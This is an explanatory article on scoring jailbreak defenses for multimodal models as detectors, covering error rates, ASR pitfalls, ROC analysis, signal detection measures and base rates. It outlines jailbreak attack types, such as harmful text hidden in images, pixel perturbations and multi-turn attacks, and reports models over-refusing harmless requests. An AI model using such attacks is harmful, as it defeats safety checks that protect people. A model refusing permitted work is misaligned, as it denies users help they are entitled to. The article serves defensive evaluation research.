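# Measuring Jailbreak Defenses as Detectors: Error Rates, Thresholds and Base Rates in Multimodal AI Safety

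## Why a jailbreak defense can be scored as a detector

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images, audio or video as well as text and reply, usually in text. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give the harmful output anyway. A defense is anything developers add to a model to stop jailbreaks, such as a filter, an extra instruction, more training or a check on what happens inside the network. Whatever its design, a defense either stops a given request or lets the model answer it, so it can err by stopping a harmless request or by letting a harmful one through.

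A user might photograph a handwritten note that asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed, and type only "please answer this". A model that would refuse the same request in typed form may answer the note, which is a miss. The opposite error is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. In an example from *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a photograph shows a girl holding a colourful parrot, and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage". Some models took "it" to mean the girl and refused. *AOR-Bench* (2026) describes over-refusal in audio, where the spoken words sound harmful alone but the background noise makes clear that the situation is innocent.

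### Attacks and defenses

Safety training tends to be strongest for text (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*), and most multimodal attacks use the other channels to get past it. Some attacks put the harmful request in an image as written words, next to a bland typed prompt. Others alter the pixels of a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, to push the model towards complying. A third kind splits the harm between image and text. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains test cases of this kind, in which each part looks low-risk until the model combines them. Speech and video offer similar openings, though there is less research on them. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio.

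To score a defense as a detector, an evaluator has to define what counts as its flag. If the flag is based on a graded score, an operator can choose the threshold above which the system stops a request, and can trace an ROC curve by varying that threshold. A defense that outputs only yes or no gives a single operating point. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), a survey of text defenses, separates defenses that detect, by flagging an input, an output or an internal state, from those that mitigate, by changing the input, the model or the reply. Detecting defenses already produce a flag, but the evaluator has to work out what counts as one in a mitigating defense.

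An input guard is a separate classifier that reads the request before the main model does. Meta's Llama Guard 4, described in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), handles text alone or text mixed with images. A guard's "unsafe" verdict is the flag, and it triggers a stock refusal. Most multimodal guards give only a verdict, but the one Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained in *SafeAtlas-VL* places a request on one of five ordered levels and adds a continuous risk score. The perplexity filter, a simple guard for text, is inherently graded because it uses a language model to measure how improbable the wording is. It blocks anything above a set value.

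Output guards read the model's reply and flag it if it is harmful. *ProGuard* (2025) labels the request and the reply each as safe or unsafe. If the model refuses a harmful request, an output guard should let the refusal pass, so a fair miss rate for the guard counts only harmful replies.

Checks on internal states use the numbers a model computes while processing a request. *HiddenDetect* (2025) compares the model's hidden state at each layer with a direction associated with refusing, combines the similarities over the layers most sensitive to safety, and flags the request if the result exceeds a configurable threshold. This result is a fully graded score, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

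The remaining families mostly work through the model's own behaviour. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a toolbox of attacks and defenses, include examples of each:

- Protective prompts, such as AdaShield-S, add a safety instruction to the request. The flag is the model's refusal, a yes or no.
- Input rewriting changes the request before the model answers it. ECSO has the model judge its own first answer and, if the verdict is bad, answer again from a text caption in place of the image. Its inner check is a yes or no, and the user sees only the final reply. JailGuard, a relative of this family, sends in several altered copies and measures how far the replies diverge, which does yield a score.
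- Safety training, such as VLGuard, fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe examples. Again the flag is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual side effect: a model trained to refuse more toxic prompts may also turn down "how to kill a python process", a harmless programming question.

When a refusal counts as the flag, evaluators have to define refusal. Li and colleagues count any direct attempt at the question as compliance, even a wrong one, and count general advice that sidesteps the question as refusal. Their human raters agreed 97.8% of the time, but where to draw the line is still a choice. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) recognises a third kind of reply, the "safe completion", which helps with the harmless part of a task and leaves out the rest. A two-way label has to count such a reply as either compliance or refusal.

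### The two-by-two table

Once the flag has a definition, any defense fits the same table. Take 1,000 invented requests, 100 of them harmful:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or refused | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Let through | 20 (misses) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the defense flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Other fields call it recall or sensitivity. The miss rate is the other 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the defense flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. If the test covers the whole system, guard and model together, the FPR is the over-refusal rate.

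Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged requests that were harmful. In the top row, 80 of the 125 flagged requests were harmful, so precision is 64%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which is 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a defense would reach on the same requests if it never flagged anything.

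Precision and accuracy both depend on the mix of harmful and harmless requests, which is very unusual in test sets. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of guards for text, images, audio and video, has about 184,000 samples, roughly 78% of them unsafe. With that mix, a guard that flagged every input would be 78% accurate and have an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.88. Many test sets are even more lopsided. The paper compares *Omni-UBench* with five earlier benchmarks that include images, audio or video, and four of those contain only unsafe requests. Without harmless requests, the right-hand column is empty, so FPR can't be computed and precision is 100% whichever requests the defense flags.

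### Attack success rate and the miss rate

Jia and colleagues observe that most work on multimodal jailbreaks relies on a single figure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts that end in a response judged harmful. Many benchmarks allow several attempts per harmful goal and count the goal as a success if any attempt works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out this convention formally, but what follows concerns single attempts. If 5% of attacks succeed against a defended model, the defense may have caught none of the other 95%, because those attacks might have failed without it.

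The reason is in the definition of success. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, state it for guards: an attack succeeds only if the guard allows it and the judge also labels the model's response as harmful. Write *c* for the model's compliance on the missed attacks, meaning the share of them that draw a harmful response. Then

ASR = (1 − TPR) × *c*

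and, rearranged,

1 − ASR = TPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − *c*).

The last term is the share of attacks that the guard missed but that failed anyway. Reading 1 − ASR as the TPR counts these attacks as detected. The two figures are equal only if the model complies with every attack the guard misses, or if the guard misses none.

A system's 1 − ASR can be much higher than its guard's TPR, because the model behind the guard also refuses attacks. If a guard receives 100 attacks, flags 30 and misses 70, and the model refuses 63 of the 70 on its own and answers 7, the guard's TPR is 30%. The ASR is 7%, so 1 − ASR is 93%. If the same guard missed the same attacks in front of a model that answers 80% of what reaches it, the ASR would be 56% and the TPR would still be 30%.

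Real results look like this too. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested guards in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text model, and reported both the miss rate and the ASR. The table shows three of their results, with added columns for 1 − ASR and TPR. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts, MultiJail here consists of harmful prompts in Bengali, and X-Teaming is an attack that works over several turns and adapts to the defense. WildGuard is a guard built on a language model, used here to check requests.

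| Guard and attack | ASR, no guard | ASR, with guard | 1 − ASR | Miss rate | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, AutoDAN | 2% | 2% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuard, MultiJail | 4.4% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 20.3% |
| WildGuard, X-Teaming | 91% | 96% | 4% | 98% | 2% |

The perplexity filter flagged none of the AutoDAN prompts, but reporting only the ASR could have made it look 98% effective. Against X-Teaming, 1 − ASR and TPR are almost equal because the model complied with nearly everything.

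I think many readers would find the MultiJail row more instructive, because comparing with the undefended model does not fix the problem with the TPR either.

WildGuard flagged a fifth of the Bengali prompts but the ASR did not change, which suggests that the model would have refused the flagged prompts anyway. If a guard leaves the model unchanged and the attacks stay fixed, the relative fall in ASR is the guard's TPR on the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Here that TPR is zero, though it is based on only about 14 successful prompts out of 315. Protective prompts and safety training change the model itself, so the relative fall in ASR can't be read as a TPR for them.

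Reported miss rates for output guards need extra care. In the same tests, the version of Llama Guard that reads replies has a reported miss rate of 2% on AutoDAN, which looks like a TPR of 98%. But the ASR was 2% both with and without this guard. The reported miss rate is evidently the number of harmful replies that got through divided by the number of all attacks, most of which the model had refused. When only harmful replies are considered, there is no evidence in these figures that the guard caught any.

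The problem is starker with multimodal models, because a guard may be unable to read the attack at all. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests plainly into images and tested two text-only guards in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images. The guards flagged 0 of 100. The ASR was still only 4% with either guard, compared with 6% with none, because the model refused most of the requests on its own. On Pixtral-12B, which answers many such requests, the ASR was 60% with no guard and 59% and 61% with the text-only guards. A guard that reads images reduced it to 2%. A low ASR without any defense is fairly common on stronger models. Jia and colleagues measured 9.67% for undefended GPT-4o on one text-in-image attack, so a defense that did nothing there would have a 1 − ASR of about 90%.

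Even the refusal rate of the whole system can be lower than 1 − ASR, because an attack can fail without anyone refusing. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 replies by the model Vicuna to requests translated into less common languages, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Jia and colleagues require a certain level of detail before they count a success, so they also count a harmful but vague answer as a failed attack. Counting both kinds of reply as failures is reasonable for measuring how much harm the system produced, but neither kind is a detection.

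The ASR uses only the left-hand column of the table, which contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how a defense treats them. The easiest way to get a perfect score is therefore to refuse everything. On the 1,000 requests above, a system that does this has an ASR of zero and a TPR of 100%, but its FPR is also 100%, and its precision and accuracy are both 10%. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the setup with the best safety figure came close to this on Google's Gemini models, where it refused between 74% and 100% of matched harmless requests.

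## ROC curves, discrimination and the choice of threshold

If a defense produces a graded score, its TPR and FPR both depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold.

### Building the curve

Suppose a guard gives ten requests, five of them harmful, a risk score between 0 and 1. An evaluator starts with a threshold above the highest score, where the guard flags nothing, and then lowers the threshold one score at a time. Each harmful request the threshold reaches moves the point on the ROC plot up by a fifth, and each harmless one moves it right by a fifth.

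| Threshold | Newly flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Harmful | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | Harmful | 0% | 40% |
| 0.80 | Harmless | 20% | 40% |
| 0.70 | Harmful | 20% | 60% |
| 0.60 | One of each | 40% | 80% |
| 0.40 | Harmless | 60% | 80% |
| 0.30 | Harmful | 60% | 100% |
| 0.20 | Harmless | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | Harmless | 100% | 100% |

Joining the points gives the curve. It always runs from the lower left corner, where the guard flags nothing, to the upper right, where it flags everything. A perfect guard would pass through the upper left corner, and a score unrelated to harm would follow the diagonal.

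Two requests share the score 0.60. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett warn that plotting tied cases one by one makes the ROC curve look too good or too bad, depending on their order. Their procedure therefore counts all tied cases before drawing the next point. Ties matter for guards that sort requests into a few severity levels, because a guard with five levels, for example, has at most four points between the corners of its curve.

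A guard that outputs only a verdict may still provide a usable score. Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from that token's probability. This works only if the evaluator can read the token probabilities.

On a finite test set, the true and false positive rates change in jumps as the threshold moves, so an evaluator has to calculate them by counting outcomes at the threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes public evaluation code that instead interpolated between neighbouring thresholds. For one classifier, the code reported an FPR of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting gave 23 false positives in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

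### AUROC, and why it can pick the wrong detector

The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless request, counting a tie as half. The ten requests above make 25 pairs of one attack and one harmless request. The attack scores higher in 19 pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 19.5/25, or 0.78. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

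AUROC is a convenient summary of how well a score ranks requests because it doesn't require a threshold. However, it averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and few operators would run a service that refuses even 10% of harmless requests. A detector can therefore have a higher AUROC than another because it performs better at thresholds that few operators would use.

Provost and Fawcett illustrate this with two invented rankers, adapted here to jailbreaks. Detector A identifies 40% of attacks with certainty, perhaps because they share a known template. It gives those attacks the highest scores and scores all other requests at random. Detector B identifies 60% of harmless requests with certainty, gives them the lowest scores, and scores the rest at random.

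| | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 40% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.70 | 40.6% | 46% | 64% |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 2.5% | 25% | 100% |

B has the higher AUROC, but it misses 97.5% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. The curves cross at an FPR of about 21%, and B is better only at higher FPRs. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, treats a comparison of AUROCs as meaningful only when the curves do not cross.

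One remedy is the partial AUROC, the area under the curve between an FPR of zero and some limit β. With β at 10%, A's partial area is 0.043 and B's is 0.0125. These raw values are hard to read, so *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a standard rescaling:

standardised partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

Here β²/2 is the area for a useless score and β is the area for a perfect one, so the result again ranges from 0.5 to 1. A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.54, which correctly ranks A above B for an operator who can't accept an FPR above 10%.

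The other remedy is to fix the FPR and report the TPR at that rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile of the scores of harmless requests. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of harmless requests in a calibration set do not exceed. On a graph of ROC curves, the detector to choose is the one whose curve is highest at the allowed FPR.

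Comparing two ROC curves by partial area can lead to a different conclusion from comparing them at a single point. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison of CT readings made with and without the patient's history. The two curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but their partial areas over the range from 0 to 10% did not.

### The security argument for low false-positive rates

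The best-known case for reporting TPR at a low FPR comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to the usual practice of scoring these attacks by average accuracy or AUROC. They compared two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. The first exposes some users with certainty, but the second is practically useless.

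Carlini and colleagues also found the problem in a real attack, which classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is low. The attack was 60% accurate on a balanced set, but only 48% accurate on its most confident 1% of predictions, and its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Its accuracy came from correctly identifying records that were not in the training data, much as detector B's AUROC comes from correctly identifying harmless requests. They recommend publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low-FPR end, and reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

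Only part of this argument applies to jailbreak defenses. In both settings a positive call is useful only if it is usually right, and a guard's false positives fall on ordinary users, who send most of the traffic. But a guard that stops one jailbreak in a thousand does almost nothing, even though a privacy attack that exposes one person in a thousand does real damage. A defender therefore needs a high TPR at a low FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues apply the argument to jailbreak detectors. They keep AUROC only as a complementary measure of ranking, after finding detectors with a high AUROC that missed most attacks of a given kind at a strict FPR.

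*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that work on detecting unfamiliar inputs usually fixes the TPR instead, reporting the FPR at a TPR of 95%. This measure suits an operator that has decided what share of attacks it can tolerate missing. A weak detector may reach that TPR only at an FPR too high for deployment.

Researchers disagree about whether ROC curves suit problems where harmful cases are rare. *Reasoning's Razor* cites work that finds them deceptively optimistic in such cases and prefers precision-recall curves. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because neither depends on how common positives are, which the evaluator often doesn't know. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* also defends the ROC curve, and recommends looking at the area at low FPR when the positive class matters most. These views are closer than they seem, because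 the curve is the same whatever the base rate, and the optimism comes from judging a detector by the whole area under the curve when only the low-FPR part is relevant.

Measuring a low FPR requires many harmless test requests. The worked example has only five, so the smallest measurable FPR above zero is 20%. With 200 requests, an FPR of 1% means two false positives, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. An evaluator needs roughly 3,000 harmless requests, with no false positives, to show with the same confidence that an FPR is below 0.1%.

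### Discrimination and criterion

Most multimodal defenses either refuse or answer, without giving a score. Signal detection theory can still be applied to a single pair of rates, how often the defense refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The theory treats the decision as if each request produced some amount of evidence of harm and the system refused whenever that evidence passed a threshold. Harmful requests produce more evidence on average, but the distributions for harmful and harmless requests overlap, so any threshold causes errors.

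Call the refusal rate on harmful requests *H* and the refusal rate on harmless ones *F*. These are the TPR and FPR of the whole system. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. It is 0 if a system refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a system with a lower c refuses more requests of both kinds.

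Two vision-language models serve as an example. Their refusal rates on typed requests without an image come from Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. The harmless requests were phrased to sound risky, so *F* is higher than it would be on ordinary traffic.

| Model | *H* | *F* | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% | 31.5% | 2.17 | −0.60 |
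| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% | 5.8% | 2.13 | 0.51 |

InternVL and Kimi have almost the same d' and differ mainly in their refusal thresholds, although InternVL looks much safer when judged on harmful requests alone. All points with the same d' lie on one ROC curve, H = Φ[z(F) + d'], where Φ is the inverse of z. The theory therefore predicts that if InternVL's threshold were changed so that it refused only 5.8% of these harmless requests, it would refuse about 72% of the harmful ones, close to Kimi's 71%.

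The same assumptions give an AUROC of Φ(d'/√2), which is about 0.94 for InternVL. Although this AUROC is high, the predicted TPR is only 44% at an FPR of 1%, and 18% at 0.1%. The gap between AUROC and low-FPR performance therefore appears even on the smooth, symmetrical curve of the standard theory, as well as in contrived examples like detectors A and B.

A single accuracy figure can't separate sensitivity (d') from criterion (c). In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models tested on a benchmark of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also warn that c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples. A model may have a lower c on one benchmark than on another simply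 because the requests in the first sound more dangerous. Comparisons of c and d' are therefore safest between systems that received identical requests.

### When the equal-variance assumption fails

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the threshold only if both distributions of evidence are normal and have the same standard deviation. They consider equal standard deviations the more doubtful assumption. An evaluator can't test it with one pair of rates, because a curve of the assumed shape passes through any single point. With several pairs, the evaluator can plot z(H) against z(F). If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for harmless requests divided by that for harmful ones, so a slope of 1 supports the assumption.

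The error can be large. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give an example in which the evidence on positive trials has 1.5 times the standard deviation of the evidence on negative ones. They set true discrimination to 1.18, measured by d_a, which is the distance between the two means divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. With a strict threshold, equivalent here to refusing 63% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests, the usual formula gives a d' of 1.33. With a lax threshold, at 95% and 84%, it gives 0.67. An evaluator who saw only these two d' values would conclude that discrimination had halved, although only the threshold had changed.

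Miyoshi and colleagues found an average ratio of about 1.4 to 1.5 across 11 human vision datasets. That figure can't be assumed to hold for AI models, but unequal spread is plausible there too, because many harmful test sets mix blunt requests with heavily disguised ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 language models on fixed sets of requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Average c was highest (0.55) with prompts that told the model to answer directly and lowest (0.30) with prompts that told it to refuse, and every model shifted in that direction. The effect on d' was smaller, though the "answer" prompts gave a higher d' (2.46) than prompts about weighing evidence (2.25) or asking for clarification (2.28). That difference might be a real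 improvement, but unequal spread alone would also produce it, because the formula overestimates d' when the threshold for refusing is high. Gupta and Tanwisuth fitted curves that assume equal spread, so their fits can't distinguish between these explanations.

When variances may differ, plotting the ROC points is safer than comparing values of d'. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* recommends this for studies of memory, where variances are usually unequal.

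When a system refuses all of the harmful requests or none of the harmless ones, d' has no finite value, because z is infinite at 0 and 100%. The usual solution is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of requests. A system that refused 100 of 100 harmful requests then has a corrected *H* of 100.5/101, or 99.5%. A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of requests. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two in simulations. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the alternative could overestimate or underestimate it. Neither did well when the simulated observer said yes to nearly everything. With a true d' of 1, an *F* of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative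 gave an average d' of 0.56.

Corrected values also depend on the size of the test. The log-linear correction gives a z(F) of −2.58 if a defense refuses none of 100 harmless requests, and −3.29 if it refuses none of 1,000. This difference alone raises d' by 0.71, so values of d' based on a perfect score are not comparable between test sets of different sizes.

### Defenses that have no score

A defense that only refuses or answers is one point on the ROC graph. *TERM* (2026) plots roughly this kind of graph for each of three models, showing the over-refusal rate and average defense success rate of the undefended model, seven existing defenses and its own method. Such a graph is far more informative than a column of ASRs. If the vertical axis is 1 − ASR, though, the points are not strictly pairs of TPR and FPR.

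Many defenses without a score do have a strength setting, such as the wording of a safety instruction or the share of refusals in the training data. Running the defense at several strengths gives points that trace a curve. Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts work this way, as does steering, which pushes a model's internal state towards refusal by an adjustable amount. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) plots refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal against the strength of the push for several steering directions. Both rates rose with strength. The directions were distinguishable at moderate strength but behaved almost identically at high strength, because refusals were near their maximum. Comparing them only at the highest setting would therefore not have shown the differences.

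Varying a strength setting traces a curve that resembles an ROC curve, but each point comes from a slightly different system. The model might refuse a request at low strength and answer it at high strength, so the curve need not reflect a single ranking of requests, and the area under it isn't the probability that an attack ranks above a harmless request.

Comparing one defense's curve with single points for its rivals can also be unfair. *BASIS* (2026), a defense against instructions hidden in the data that a model reads, plots its main method as a curve by varying a threshold, but shows the baseline defenses only at their selected thresholds. A baseline that looks worse at its selected threshold might have matched the new method at another.

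### The random-refusal baseline

Refusing more requests reduces attack success even if the extra refusals have nothing to do with harm. To see how much of a defense's effect this could explain, take an undefended model with rates *F* and *H*, and add a coin toss. Whenever the model is about to answer, it refuses instead with probability *p*. The model was going to answer a share 1 − F of harmless requests, and it now refuses a fraction *p* of those. The same happens to the 1 − H of harmful requests that it was going to answer. The new rates are

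F' = F + p(1 − F)

H' = H + p(1 − H).

As *p* goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the undefended model to the upper right corner, where the system refuses everything. The slope of the line is (1 − H)/(1 − F). A defense on the line adds no ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since its extra refusals fall on the two in the same proportion as the coin's, and a defense below the line does worse than the coin.

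To check a published result against this baseline, the evaluator computes (H' − H)/(1 − H), the share of previously answered harmful requests that the defense now refuses, and (F' − F)/(1 − F), the same share for harmless requests. If the two are equal, the defense is on the line. The table applies this check to an invented model and four ways of defending it.

| | *F* | *H* | Newly refused, harmless | Newly refused, harmful | d' |
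|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 10% | 70% | – | – | 1.81 |
| Coin toss, *p* = 50% | 55% | 85% | 50% | 50% | 0.91 |
| Defense X | 60% | 85% | 56% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Defense Y | 22% | 85% | 13% | 50% | 1.81 |
| Defense Z | 12% | 85% | 2% | 50% | 2.21 |

All four defenses halve the share of harmful requests that the model answers, from 30% to 15%, so they would look equal if a paper reported only that figure. X is worse than chance. Y is far above the chance line, but its d' is the same as the undefended model's, so under the equal-variance assumption, lowering the model's own refusal threshold would have achieved as much. Only Z separates harmful from harmless requests better than the undefended model does.

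The random-refusal line is a minimum standard. It assumes nothing about the distributions of evidence, but a defense can beat it merely by making the model refuse more readily on the evidence it already has. Matching the undefended model's d' is a tougher test, but it depends on an assumption about those distributions that may not hold. The strongest test is to vary the undefended model's willingness to refuse, for instance with a plain safety instruction, and check whether the new defense lies above the resulting curve. All of these comparisons, including the random-refusal line, need the undefended model's refusal rate on the same harmless requests.

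### Dominance and the convex hull

One defense dominates another if it has a higher TPR and a lower FPR, or is better on one rate and equal on the other. On the graph, it lies above the other, to its left, or both. An operator who cares only about these two rates has no reason to choose the dominated defense.

Often neither defense dominates the other. Suppose defense P has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 50%, Q has 10% and 60%, and R has 20% and 90%. Each stops more attacks than the one before but also blocks more harmless requests. Q is never the best choice, because an operator could send a random 44% of requests to R and the rest to P, which would give the same 10% FPR with a TPR of about 68%. Provost and Fawcett prove that, in general, choosing at random between two classifiers can reach any point on the straight line that joins them. The random-refusal baseline is the special case in which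 one of the two refuses everything.

The convex hull is the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of all the points, from the lower left corner to the upper right. Provost and Fawcett show that a classifier can be the best for some combination of base rate and error costs only if it lies on this hull. Q lies below the line from P to R, so it is never the best choice. An undefended model belongs on the graph too. If it lies on the hull and a new defense lies below the hull, the defense has not improved on what operators could already achieve.

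The random mixture is mainly useful as a baseline for comparison. If it were deployed, an attacker could resend a blocked request until the more permissive defense received it.

It seems uncommon for one method to have the highest ROC curve throughout. Provost and Fawcett cite a comparison of six learning methods on six medical data sets in which this never happened. In their own study of ten data sets, a single method dominated on only one data set. Those were ordinary classifiers from the 1990s, so the result doesn't show how often one jailbreak defense dominates another. It does suggest some suspicion of claims that one defense is the best when they rest on a single operating point for each defense. In the example, P and R both remain on the hull, and the choice between them depends on how common attacks are and how serious each kind of error is.

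## Base rates, the cost of each error and repeated attempts

An operator who blocks a flagged request or suspends the account that sent it needs to know how likely the request is to be harmful. This probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful.

### From error rates to PPV

Write π for the base rate. Of all traffic, a share π × TPR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR is harmless and flagged. Bayes' rule gives the harmful part of all flags:

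PPV = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The table applies the formula to one guard, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, at three illustrative base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful requests per million | Attacks caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Suppose a guard flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, nearly all its flags are correct. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the guard stops 900 attacks per million requests but also 9,990 harmless requests, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

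Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds before the flag × (TPR / FPR)

The likelihood ratio is TPR/FPR, here 90. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds of harm are 1 to 999 before a flag and 90 to 999 after it, or about 1 to 11. On the ROC graph, the likelihood ratio is the slope of the line from the lower left corner to the operating point. On a curve of the usual shape, this slope falls as the operator lowers the threshold.

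The odds form also gives the minimum likelihood ratio a detector needs for at least half of its flags to be right, which is (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, puts this minimum at 32 for a base rate of 3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 999, so even a guard that caught every attack would need an FPR of about 0.1% or lower.

Raising the example guard's TPR from 90% to 100% would therefore increase its PPV only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting its FPR from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise PPV to 47.4%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the same PPV for a defense against deepfake fraud that lets 99.9% of legitimate interactions pass, also at a base rate of 0.1%.

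The share of passed requests that are harmless is much less informative when attacks are rare. It is 99.99% for the example guard, but it would be 99.9% with no guard.

### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the TPR to 70% would reduce that share to about 58%, while keeping the TPR at 100% and raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%.

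Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He compared his requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target. He assumed his intrusion frequencies and had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He relied instead on studies of industrial plant operators to suggest that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

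When a jailbreak guard blocks requests automatically, its false alarms affect users whose harmless requests are blocked, rather than a security officer who might lose patience. The argument applies more directly if staff review flagged conversations or decide whether to close an account. With a PPV of 8%, a reviewer reads about twelve flagged conversations to find one attack.

### Figures that change with the test mix

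Precision, F1 and accuracy change with the test set's mix of harmful and benign requests, but TPR, FPR and the likelihood ratio do not. Here are the results for the guard above on two test sets.

| | 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 1,000 harmful, 99,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.9% |

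F1 falls by a third and accuracy rises, although the guard has not changed.

*CT0* (2026), which describes a family of cybersecurity models, reports results for a screening system in which a fast classifier sends doubtful requests to a slower one. On 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all written in the style of jailbreaks, the system had a precision of 98.4% and an FPR of 14.8%. Flagging every request would have given a precision of 90.5% on that set. The system's likelihood ratio is only about 6.4, which means a PPV of about 6% at a base rate of 1%. Readers can calculate this because the paper reports both the FPR and the precision.

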